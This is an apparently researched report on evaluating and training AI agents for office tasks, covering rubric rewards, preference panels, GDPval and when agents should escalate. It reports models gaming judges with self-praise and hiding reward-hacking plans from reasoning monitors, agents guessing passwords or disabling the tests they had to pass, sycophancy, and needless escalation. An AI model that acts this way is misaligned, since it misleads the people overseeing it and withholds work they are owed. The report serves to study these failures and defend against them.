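Mahmoud and colleagues trained models to answer medical and science questions, so applying their results to tact and discretion is an inference, but it seems reasonable because rubrics for office work have a similar imbalance. Five of the six checks on the email about Dana reward including something. If they all count equally, a draft can earn five-sixths of the marks while revealing that her leave is medical. In CoworkerBench, 404 of the 566 checks require an action and the other 162 forbid one, and agents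 already do worse on the prohibitions. A model that learned to earn marks by adding material would also have more chances to say too much.

Requiring every check to pass, as CoworkerBench does, would reduce this risk, but the model may learn little from hard days. If every attempt at a task fails, they all get the same score, so training does not favour the one that came closest.

The judge's leniency would remain a problem even under this rule. CoworkerBench's judge passes some failures by agents that have not trained on its verdicts. If a developer used the same judge for training, the agents could learn to leak information in ways it tends to miss.

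### Removing criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives a model the same target at every step. Many rubrics also repeat generic criteria such as "well-organized", so a model that learns to open every answer with a bulleted summary can earn that credit on thousands of prompts. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the reward for such shortcuts by leaving a random part of each rubric out of the score at every training step. The same shortened rubric applies to all attempts at a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

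They trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, graded the models on separate benchmarks. The table shows the scores Sonnet gave the largest model, in percent.

| Criteria removed at each step | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
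| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Removing criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it. With half the criteria missing at each step, the science score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. The peaks differ little, so stopping training in time would have helped more than removing criteria. At its peak, the model trained on the full science rubric scored about ten points higher than the late-training average for models trained with criteria removed. But the training judge's score keeps rising after the peak, so a developer would need something like the more expensive judge's periodic grades to know when to stop.

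Removing 60 percent of the criteria did slightly worse than removing none, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Near-duplicate criteria also weaken the method, because if each has a 50 percent chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and removing them together improved the results in both subjects at every model size.

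Giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished a model's attempts had the opposite effect. In medicine, the late score was 27.0, compared with 28.2 with no intervention. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the weighting may concentrate training on the criteria the model is learning to game. They ran each condition once, so small differences like this could be due to chance.

In office work, randomly removing checks from the score could be risky when those checks are prohibitions. On any training step that left out the check about Dana's medical leave, a draft that revealed the leave but was otherwise good would get full marks. A developer could keep such checks in the score at every step. Random removal also cannot add a check that the rubric never had.

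### Checking criteria with a program

An appealing but wrong response is less likely to get a high score from a program than from a judge model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) train models to answer questions about images, and use a program to score each criterion that has a definite answer. A language model first extracts the relevant value from the response, such as a time or the letter of a multiple-choice option, and the program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model cannot see the correct value, because it might copy that instead of reporting what the response says. A judge model scores the remaining criteria.

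To test the grading, the researchers wrote 1,000 bad responses, including some that never gave a final answer and some designed to fool the grader. Removing the program raised undeserved credit from 11.5 to 15.1 percent on the responses with no final answer, and from 18.0 to 21.2 percent on those designed to fool the grader. On ordinary responses, accuracy was almost the same with the program (95.0 percent) as without it (95.3 percent), so a developer who tested only those would have seen no benefit.

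The improvement is modest, and the method works only for some checks. In the email about Dana, a program could compare the return date with the calendar, but it could not determine whether "wishing her a good recovery" reveals too much.

Yu and colleagues also separate essential criteria from additional ones, and they give no reward to a response that fails an essential one. This works like the veto for serious faults, and it would probably protect Dana's privacy better than checking the date.

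### Updating the rubric during training

Changing the rubric is the only remedy here that can correct an omission. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues argue that a rubric written in advance can miss behaviour that emerges as the model changes. Their method draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of responses during training. In another 2025 paper, He, Li and colleagues noticed that models had begun adding long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge, and proposed criteria against it.

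For the email about Dana, a reviewer could compare the latest drafts with earlier ones every few hundred training steps. If the new drafts had started to wish her a good recovery, the reviewer would add such wishes to the judge's list of disclosures to reject. The model might then find another hint, so the reviewer would have to keep checking. Each change to the list also makes earlier and later scores hard to compare, so the developer would need a separate, fixed test to measure progress.

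Mahmoud and colleagues list updated rubrics and additional prohibitions as next steps, so their study does not show how much either would have helped.

### Detecting reward hacking from training runs

A reviewer who has to keep checking a model would benefit from knowing when to check. To study this, Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a judge by adding a bonus whenever a response contained a chosen feature. The feature was either certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on instruction-following and health tasks. Because they knew what earned the bonus, they could estimate when the model began to exploit it.

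The model picked up the feature that earned a bonus in six of the eight runs, starting between step 68, for blessings in health answers, and step 478, for self-praise in instruction following. It tended to pick up a feature sooner if that feature had often appeared in good answers early in training. Self-praise had appeared mostly in poor answers, which may explain why it took so long. Self-praise also did the most damage in the health runs. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without a bonus, but only 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise.

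Warmth is common in good emails, so a judge that overrated it might give a model an easy way to score higher without writing better emails. But six runs of one small model are weak evidence for a general rule.

The researchers also built a detector, an agent that reads the training log without information about the bonus. It compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut, counts how often the shortcut appears and narrows down when it began. The best version detected hacking in all six runs and placed its start within 20 steps of the reference point on average, though it was 82 steps late in one run. Simpler monitors that examined each step on its own missed the hacking in three of the six runs. A single email that wishes Dana well looks harmless, and the problem is visible only when nearly every email does it.

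Each of these runs had one planted bias, whereas a real judge has several at once, which could make it harder to find when hacking starts. The detector also doesn't correct the hacking, so someone still has to stop the run or change the reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They have the model write responses while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those responses with and without the rubric. The gap between the two likelihoods narrows as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without being shown it. With the weak judge, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. A developer could use this to decide when to stop training, but the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric omits.

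### Penalizing the admission

Developers can also look for shortcuts in the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which sometimes includes a plan to exploit a flaw in the grading. Google found evidence that penalizing models for writing such plans can teach them to leave the plans out of their reasoning.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. During training, language about hacking became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without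 mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

The same process made hints about Dana more common. If the grader detects shortcuts mainly when the model mentions them, unmentioned shortcuts score best, and training makes them more likely. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. That is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, but not that it caused the increase in hacking. Google gives this case as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

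Something similar could happen with an agent's messages to its colleagues, although Google's run did not test this. For example, the agent at the television station might offer the advertiser an unapproved slot and then report the mistake to the sales manager. If the judge would have missed the offer without that report, failing the agent for that day rewards staying silent about mistakes. A developer could lower the risk by having the judge check the messages to the advertiser for the offer, whether or not the agent reports it, and by giving separate credit for telling the manager.

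## Asking people which response they prefer

Mahmoud and colleagues trained medical models on rubrics. Judges who had the rubric scored these models higher than the original model, but the same judges usually preferred the original when they compared answers without the rubric. A preference panel also compares answers without a rubric, with people as the judges.

### From choices to a score

Suppose an employer wants to compare how two agents answer the coworker who asks about Dana. It recruits 50 people, who might be ordinary office workers or human resources specialists. Each person sees the coworker's question and one reply from each agent, in random order and without the agents' names, then picks the one they prefer or calls it a tie. In some panels, a person wrote one of the two replies, and raters aren't told which, because some raters would otherwise favor or penalize the AI's reply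 because an AI wrote it.

The simplest score is the win rate, but evaluators differ in how they count ties. An agent that wins 40 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 40 has a win rate of 40 percent if only wins count, 50 percent if ties count as half a win, and 60 percent if ties count as wins.

A win rate also depends on the opponent. To put many agents on one scale, evaluators often use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent a score s and assumes that

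chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Equal scores give each agent a 50 percent chance. To go from a win rate p to a difference in scores, the evaluator reverses the formula:

sA − sB = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 60 percent win rate therefore means a score difference of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. Win rates depend only on the differences between scores, so the evaluator fixes one agent's score and a program finds the scores for the others that make the panel's choices most likely.

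This allows comparisons between agents that raters never compared directly. If A beats B 60 percent of the time and B beats C 60 percent of the time, A's score is 0.81 higher than C's, and A should beat C about 69 percent of the time. But the prediction can fail when raters want different things. Suppose three customers rank a blunt, a formal and a warm apology from best to worst. The first ranks them blunt, formal, warm; the second formal, warm, blunt; and the third warm, blunt, formal. Two of the three customers prefer blunt to formal, two prefer formal to warm, and two prefer warm to blunt. The model gives all three apologies the same score and predicts an even split for each pair.

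Small panels also give imprecise estimates. After 100 independent comparisons with a 60 percent win rate, the true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 70 percent. An evaluator needs nearly 400 comparisons to distinguish a 55 percent preference from an even split.

### GDPval

The best-known expert panel for office work comes from *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). *GDPval* contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years of experience wrote the tasks from their own work, after passing an interview, a background check and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the document, spreadsheet or other product that a professional made in response.

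OpenAI published 220 of the tasks and used them for its main results. Other experts from the same occupation saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled products. They ranked the products and explained their rankings in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times and three experts graded each attempt, so a model's score is based on 1,980 comparisons.

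The graders could sometimes guess who had made each file, because Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names but left the style alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude models tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally gave its own name.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, winning or tying 47.6 percent of its comparisons with the professionals' work. It was especially good at appearance, including layout, while GPT-5 was especially good at following instructions and calculating correctly. An employer who cares more about correct figures than attractive slides might reasonably have chosen GPT-5.

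### How far the graders agreed

To measure agreement, the researchers gave each verdict a value of 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Two graders' agreement on a comparison is 1 minus the difference between their values, so they get 0.5 if one picks a winner and the other calls a tie. Agreement between human experts averaged 71 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected if both graders picked winners by tossing coins.

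If every comparison had a right answer and graders made independent mistakes, 71 percent agreement would mean that each grader was right about 82 percent of the time. A majority of three would then be right about 92 percent of the time. But adding graders would not settle a comparison between a thorough report and a short one if some experts value thoroughness and others want something they can read before a meeting.

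OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5. It agreed with the human experts 66 percent of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. The grader agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's more capable models, and the researchers point to earlier evidence that models often favour their own answers. Both kinds of agreement were highest for weak models, whose work was easy to tell from a professional's. Agreement may therefore fall as models improve, which is when evaluators most need to make fine distinctions. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

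### GDPval in late 2026

Models have since passed the professionals on this measure, and the best model wins or ties roughly 74 percent of the time in updated results. By default, the research group Epoch AI shows a stricter win rate that leaves out ties, so two charts of the same benchmark can show different figures.

GDPval has become less prominent in OpenAI's announcements. EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra. But the company's economists still use it. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) compares gains on GDPval with growth in business customers' use of its most capable models. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). With so few departments, chance could easily produce a correlation of that size.

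The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval with the same tasks. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess that works like the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale. On the usual Elo scale, a 60 percent win rate corresponds to a lead of about 70 points. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. Each rating has a margin of error of about 26 points, so the order of these three is uncertain. Even if Claude's ten-point lead over Kimi is real, Claude would be expected to win only about 51 percent of their comparisons. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's overall index of model ability uses nine tests and leaves out GDPval.

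Writing a document that people prefer to a professional's is also different from doing the professional's job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

### Judging only the finished document

GDPval graders see what a model produced, but not the messages colleagues would have received while it worked. Suppose two agents prepare identical market summaries. One asked the right analyst a single question, while the other sent the finance director six questions and forwarded a confidential forecast to a supplier. Graders who see only the summaries would rate the two agents equally.

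Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their tasks exclude communication between people, personal information and work that depends heavily on unwritten knowledge. Each request also supplies the full context, and the model gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. In a follow-up experiment, they cut the requests to 42 percent of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data. GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the context. But an agent that asked a sensible question about a vague request would presumably lose to one that guessed and handed in a finished report.

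Real jobs do not necessarily solve this problem. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 322 paid jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, with experienced freelancers grading the work against rubrics. For privacy reasons, the graders did not see the messages between the original client and freelancer, which could have shown what the client really wanted or whether the freelancer raised a problem in time.

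Models can rank very differently on documents than on conduct. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 133 Elo points on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, equivalent to winning about 68 percent of comparisons. In CoworkerBench, where the judge reads everything the agent sends, Gemini 4 Carbon scored about eight percentage points higher than Claude Opus 5.5, although the selection of workdays may have put Claude at a disadvantage.

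An evaluator can also show the panel the messages. Raters could then notice the forwarded forecast, but they would have more to read in comparisons that already take more than an hour.

### One score for people who want different things

A panel's result can be accurate on average and still be a bad guide to how to write to many recipients. Suppose an agent has to tell colleagues about errors in their reports. A panel compares a blunt message ("The totals on page 4 are wrong. Please fix them today.") with a gentle one that starts by thanking the colleague for the work, and 55 percent of the raters prefer the blunt message while 45 percent prefer the gentle one.

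The Bradley-Terry model gives the blunt message a lead of ln(0.55 / 0.45), or about 0.20. An agent that always picks the message with the higher score will be blunt with everyone. If recipients have the same preferences as the panel, 45 percent of them will get the version they like less. The agent would do much better by learning what each recipient likes, but a single score doesn't record individual preferences.

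The same lead could also come from a panel in which everyone is nearly indifferent and picks the blunt message 55 percent of the time. In that case, it hardly matters which message the agent sends. The score doesn't show how much people care, either. If bluntness saves 55 people a few seconds each and humiliates the other 45, the gentle message is probably the better default.

Training can turn a slight majority into a fixed habit. Developers often train a model to earn high scores from a reward model, a second model that predicts people's choices. They usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard version of this method, the best possible result for the training program is

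odds of blunt after training = odds before training × exp(score difference / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the model starts out equally likely to write either message. When β is 1, it ends up writing the blunt one 55 percent of the time, like the panel. When β is 0.1, the figure is 88 percent, and when β is 0.05, it is 98 percent. No rater has made a mistake, but nearly every colleague now gets the blunt message.

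The evaluator can reduce the problem by telling raters who the recipient is and estimating separate scores for different kinds of recipient, such as a new employee or a colleague who has asked for direct criticism. This requires more comparisons, and some differences between people will remain within each group.

### Who should judge tact

A panel's result also depends on who is on it. For example, an agent might draft a reply for an account manager to send to a customer whose delivery was late for the second time. At least four people could rate that draft, and each knows something the others don't.

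| Rater | What this person knows | What could distort the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sender (the account manager) | The history with the customer, and what the message is meant to achieve | Wanting to look good, or to avoid admitting fault |
| Recipient (the customer) | How the message comes across | Wanting a refund or an exception |
| Sender's manager | Company policy, and who may promise what | Judging from the company's side, or by personal taste |
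| Outside expert | How similar messages usually go over | Not knowing this customer or this office |

No experiment seems to have had all four rate the same messages, so the case for each rests on what they know and want. The recipient is the natural choice for judging tone, because a message that offends its reader has failed even if an expert admires it. But recipients are poor judges of whether the agent should have promised something. A customer, for example, would probably prefer a reply that offers a full refund, even if nobody had approved the refund.

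The coworker who asks about Dana is an even worse judge of discretion. They may prefer the reply that explains why she is away, but the harm falls on Dana, who is neither part of the conversation nor one of the four raters. An evaluator could ask recipients to rate only tone, and have someone who knows the rules and has no stake in the answer judge whether the reply keeps promises and confidences. Averaging all the ratings into one number would let a high rating for tone offset a breach of privacy.

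### People's preference for agreement

Another weakness of recipients as raters is that they tend to like being agreed with. Researchers call an AI model sycophantic when it flatters people or agrees with them even though criticism would help them more. A manager with a flawed plan may give a higher rating to an agent that calls the plan excellent than to one that points out the flaw.

The problem predates today's agents. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier evidence that people's recorded preferences can favour responses that agree with the user even when those responses are no more truthful. It also cites work in which sycophantic help misled people solving problems.

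Experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) measured how strong this preference is. Participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9 percent higher on average than other responses. The result was the same whether the chats were hypothetical or live. They also said they were 13 percent more likely to use the sycophantic model again for similar questions.

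In one study from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic AI 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. The topic of conversation and the order in which people talked to the three AIs made no significant difference.

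Participants who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely than the others to report that it had understood them best, but no more likely to report that it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often credited it with objective advice. So the participants did not simply mistake flattery for good advice. Many of them wanted to feel understood, which is a legitimate thing to want and part of what makes a message tactful. A developer would be wrong to treat their choices as judgments of the advice's quality.

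These experiments measured people's choices but did not train a model on them, so they do not establish how much sycophancy such training would add. The calculation for the blunt message suggests that it could add a lot. If raters prefer agreement even slightly and the reward model learns this, training with a weak penalty can turn that slight preference into constant agreement. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after it made the model too flattering, though a product update changes many things at once.

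The risk is smaller for an expert comparing two financial reports for GDPval than for a manager rating feedback on their own plan, because the expert is not the person being flattered. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* is designed to measure more than such ratings. It gives a model four personas, from objective to strongly sycophantic, and has people use them in everyday tasks. In one task, people revise their writing after receiving feedback on it, which can show whether the persona they rate most highly also leads to the best final drafts.

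### Faults nobody wrote into a rubric

Despite these problems, a person comparing two documents can object to any fault, including those a rubric's author didn't think of. In *JudgmentBench*, for example, lawyers' direct choices distinguished good responses from weaker ones better than the rubric scores did.

In GDPval, more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced contained stray black squares. An accountant would be unlikely to write "contains no black squares" into a rubric for a tax memo, but anyone who opens the file will notice them. According to the experts' written explanations, GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. The researchers then instructed the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them before handing them in. The black squares disappeared, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

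In the same way, a rater reading an agent's emails may notice that an apology repeats the customer's name in every sentence, or that a message of sympathy ends by asking about an invoice. The evaluator can then add the fault to the rubric and have a judge model look for it in thousands of other messages. Combining the methods this way makes sense because panels are slow and expensive, while rubrics are cheap to apply.

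Comparing two replies reveals only faults that raters can see and that differ between the replies. If both replies disclose that Dana's leave is medical, raters pick the one they like better, and it gets the same credit as a reply that kept the reason private.

### Better raters, more context and written reasons

Using experts helps most when recognizing a fault takes knowledge, as with a wrong tax treatment. Experts still disagree, as the 71 percent agreement in GDPval shows. When Patwardhan and colleagues had more experts review GPT-5 work that had lost its comparison, those experts preferred the model's version in about 23 percent of their ratings. It is less obvious who the experts on tact are, since a lawyer may know what an employer can disclose about medical leave and still write a cold email.

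More context can change a rater's verdict. A rater who sees only the reply "Dana is away until the 14th, and I hope she feels better soon" may find it kind, but one who knows that the agent learned of the illness from a private calendar entry, and that the coworker receiving the reply knew nothing about it, should recognize that it discloses private information. To rate workplace judgment, people therefore need to see at least the earlier messages and be told what the agent knew and who was allowed to know it.

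Giving raters more context makes each comparison more expensive. In GDPval, experts took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task, time that Patwardhan and colleagues value at $86. At that rate, 1,980 comparisons would cost about $170,000 for one model, although the cost per comparison falls when graders rank several products at once. It would rise if graders also had to read a day's worth of email for each comparison. An evaluator could show raters the full record only for a sample of cases and for those on which the first raters disagree.

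Written reasons add less work, since the rater has already read the responses. They let an evaluator distinguish a vote based on layout from one based on a breach of confidentiality, while a win rate counts both equally. Yi and colleagues have freelancers comment on every criterion, so a developer can see what to fix. But people may not know why they preferred a response, and may give the reason that sounds most respectable. In GDPval's analysis of why models lost, the researchers left a case unlabelled when the grader's rationale was unclear.

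Rating how bad a losing response is adds information that neither the choice nor the win rate contains. The experts who re-examined GPT-5's losing work most often rated it acceptable but weaker than the professional's. About 29 percent of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3 percent were "catastrophic", a category that includes insulting a customer or recommending fraud. A narrow loss and a response that insults a customer lower the win rate by the same amount, but an employer wouldn't let a model that insults customers handle its email.

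A developer who trains a model on the winning choices alone loses all this information again. The developer could instead rule out any reply with a severe fault, as some rubrics do, and set aside votes whose only stated reason is that the reply agreed with the rater. Raters might learn to give other reasons, so someone would still need to check whether the winning replies are becoming more flattering.

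## Scoring the decision to ask or escalate

Suppose an agent deletes old drafts from a client folder without asking. To score whether it should have asked, an evaluator needs a standard for when a question is worth the interruption.

### The cost rule

Let p be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss from acting on a wrong guess, q the chance that asking prevents that loss, and c the cost of interrupting someone. An agent that acts without asking has an expected loss of pL. An agent that asks always pays c, and it still suffers the loss if its guess was wrong and the answer didn't help, which adds p(1 − q)L. Asking is therefore cheaper when

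c + p(1 − q)L < pL

which simplifies to

p × q × L > c

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the manager wants to keep the drafts, and that restoring them would take 240 minutes. Asking would take 10 minutes of the manager's time and would certainly settle the matter. The expected benefit of asking is 0.1 × 1 × 240 = 24 minutes, so asking saves 14 minutes on average. With these numbers, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being wrong exceeds 10/240, or about 4 percent. But if the manager skims messages and gives a useful answer only 40 percent of the time, the expected benefit falls to 9.6 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes asking takes, so the question is no longer worth asking.

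The rule compares asking only with acting on the best guess. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general version from 1960s decision theory. The agent compares the best result it can expect now with the best it can expect after hearing the answer, and it asks when the improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

The general version can lead to a different choice. Suppose the agent could move the drafts to an archive, and deleting them later would take five minutes if the manager wanted them gone. Archiving would then add 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes of expected work. Asking first could save at most those 4.5 minutes, so it isn't worth the 10 minutes the question takes. An evaluator who gave credit only for asking would penalize archiving, even though it is the best choice.

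*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested how closely models follow such a rule. The study assumes that the person who receives an escalated decision always settles it, so q is 1 and the agent should escalate when its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. The researchers gave eight models cases from records of human decisions, such as loan approvals, and told them how accurate a simple prediction was for similar cases. They then estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

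That threshold ranged from 53 percent for GPT-5-mini to over 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to escalate even when a prediction was almost certainly right. A model's size did not predict its threshold. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as escalating, the share of its decisions that fit the rule rose from 64.7 to 75.8 percent, and to 87.1 percent with more reasoning.

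They also trained a small model on worked examples of the calculation, and it then made almost no errors. But when the model wasn't told the accuracy, it made up a figure, and its score fell to about 84 percent. An agent at work has to estimate its own chance of being wrong, and models in the study overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the conditions tested.

### Information, permission and handover

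An agent may contact someone because it lacks a fact, because it lacks permission, or because someone else should take over the decision. Each reason calls for contacting a different person.

| What the agent needs | Example | Suitable recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Which of these two files is the final report? | Anyone who knows |
| Permission | May I permanently delete these drafts? | Someone with authority over the drafts |
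| Handover | A customer has complained twice and wants compensation | Someone who can decide the case and has time to take it on |

Choosing the wrong recipient lowers q in the cost rule. For example, a colleague may know which report is final but lack the authority to approve deleting the drafts.

An agent may need permission even when it knows every relevant fact. At the television station in CoworkerBench, for example, the agent needed the sales manager's approval no matter how suitable the replacement slot was. A low chance of error doesn't give an agent authority, so an evaluator should treat required approvals as fixed limits and apply the cost rule only to choices within them.

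*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) found that answers are less useful when an agent combines different kinds of question in one request. Whenever the agent stopped to ask something, the researchers told it to go ahead. The agent acted in 97.5 percent of cases after a simple request for permission, 75 percent when the request also asked for information, and 65 percent when it offered an alternative, because a plain yes did not answer the whole question.

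A handover also has to come at the right time. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, took coding tasks that agents could solve and introduced faults, such as a folder that the agent did not have permission to edit. For each fault, they specified in advance what the agent would have to see to know that it could not continue without outside help. They could then distinguish agents that gave up too early from agents that kept trying too long. Some faults cleared on a retry, so an agent could not get the best score by always escalating.

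Across eight models, the agent collected enough evidence to know it needed outside help in 98.6 percent of the runs that required it, but 33.5 percent still used up all 80 steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Adding a tool for escalating to a person and instructions on when to use it cut the share of runs that exhausted their steps from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The messages almost always named the problem, but 35.7 percent only partly described what the agent had already done and checked. The recipient would have to work out the rest, which adds to c.

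Waiting can also make a handover less effective. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment in Alibaba's customer service, found that human workers were much less able to restore service quality once an algorithm had detected a frustrated customer. Workers who stepped in earlier on their own initiative could resolve problems and partly improve the customer's mood. The frustrated customers may have had harder problems, but if the delay caused the difference, q falls while an agent waits.

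### Several agents and one busy person

The burden of a question also depends on who else is waiting for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models several agents that share one person's limited attention.

Each agent lacks one fact. For example, an agent buying equipment may not know the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can search old records or do work that doesn't depend on the missing fact. It can also send the manager a question, but the manager is only sometimes available and answers at most one question per period. While the question is pending, the agent can keep searching and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The model adds up the costs of delay, searching, notifying the manager and the manager's time spent answering.

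Every failed search makes it more likely that the records don't contain the fact. For a single agent with no other work left, the best policy has two thresholds, both measured in failed searches. One determines when the agent should ask, and the other determines when it should stop searching if it has asked but the manager is unavailable. After asking, another search is worthwhile when

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of delay per period / chance that the manager is available) > cost of a search

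In one example, the penalties are 1 for an answer from the manager, 1 for each period of delay, and 0.1 for a search. The manager is available half the time, so a successful search avoids an expected penalty of 1 + 1/0.5 = 3. The records have a 60 percent chance of containing the fact, and if they do, each search finds it half the time. After four failed searches, the next has a 4.3 percent chance of success and an expected benefit of 0.13, which exceeds the 0.1 penalty, so the agent should search again. After five, the chance is 2.2 percent and the expected benefit is 0.07, so the agent should stop searching.

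How soon the agent should ask depends on the penalty for notifying the manager. If the penalty is 1.5 or less, the agent should ask immediately. If it is 3, the agent should search once before asking, and if it is 8, three times. Once the agent has sent the question, the penalty applies whatever it does next, so it no longer affects whether the agent should keep searching.

An agent with other work to do may need to ask sooner, because it can use the time while it waits. In another example, with one unit of unfinished work, the best first move changes from searching to asking, and the chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50 to 75 percent. An evaluator who ranked agents by how rarely they asked would therefore penalize good planning.

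The two thresholds apply to a single agent. With several agents, the manager can't give each question a fixed priority, because the best order depends on which other questions are waiting. In one of the paper's examples, task A is urgent but its missing fact is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its fact probably isn't. If these are the only two tasks, the manager should answer A first. If a third task also needs the manager's answer, the manager should answer B first while A's agent searches, because a successful search leaves the manager free to answer the third task.

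An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as tasks are added, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation. They calculate the lowest cost for each task alone and for each pair of tasks sharing the manager. The extra cost of sharing is the pair's price of attention. For example, two agents might only be able to wait for a manager who is available half the time, with each period of delay costing 4 for one task and 1 for the other. Sharing makes the less urgent task wait two extra periods on average, so the price is 2.

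In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method's average cost was within 0.07 percent of the optimum. Its cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking about the most urgent task. Language model agents then carried out purchasing tasks under the same policies. When the manager was rarely available and searches had a high cost, the method reduced cost by an average of 11.2 percent compared with a policy that ignored the other agents. This average covers only ten sets of tasks, and the reductions varied widely.

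The agents in this model never act on a guess, and every answer they receive is correct. The model shows how to estimate c when people are busy, but it leaves out the choice between guessing and asking that the basic cost rule describes.

### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench, which Scale AI released in April 2026, tests whether agents recognize that they need to ask. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. The researchers modified existing tasks by adding 1,131 blockers, about four per task. A blocker is a gap or conflict in the instructions that the agent can't resolve by itself. About 42 percent are missing information, 36 percent are ambiguous requests and 22 percent are contradictions.

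In one database task, for example, the agent has to count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines how quick a stop must be. Every blocker has to be realistic and prevent a correct solution. The answer can't appear anywhere in the agent's files or be easy to guess, and resolving one blocker must not reveal another.

Agents usually discover the blockers only as they work. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 63 percent of the blockers in database tasks when it had full access, but only 11 percent when it could read the task and not inspect the database. A test that allowed questions only at the start would therefore miss much of the skill of asking about blockers.

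A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, answers questions in place of a person. It compares each question with a list of blockers and returns the stored answer if the question targets one of them. Otherwise, it replies "irrelevant question". If a question covers several blockers, the model gives the answer to at most one. According to human labels, 97 percent of the questions the model accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91 percent of the relevant ones.

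The researchers kept a task only if models almost always failed it without asking and at least one model usually succeeded when given all the answers. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts.

| Model | Database, full information | Database, may ask | Software, full information | Software, may ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 38% | 69% | 12% |
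| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 34% | 88% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | 86% | 17% | 64% | 2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 87% | 5% | 72% | 3% |

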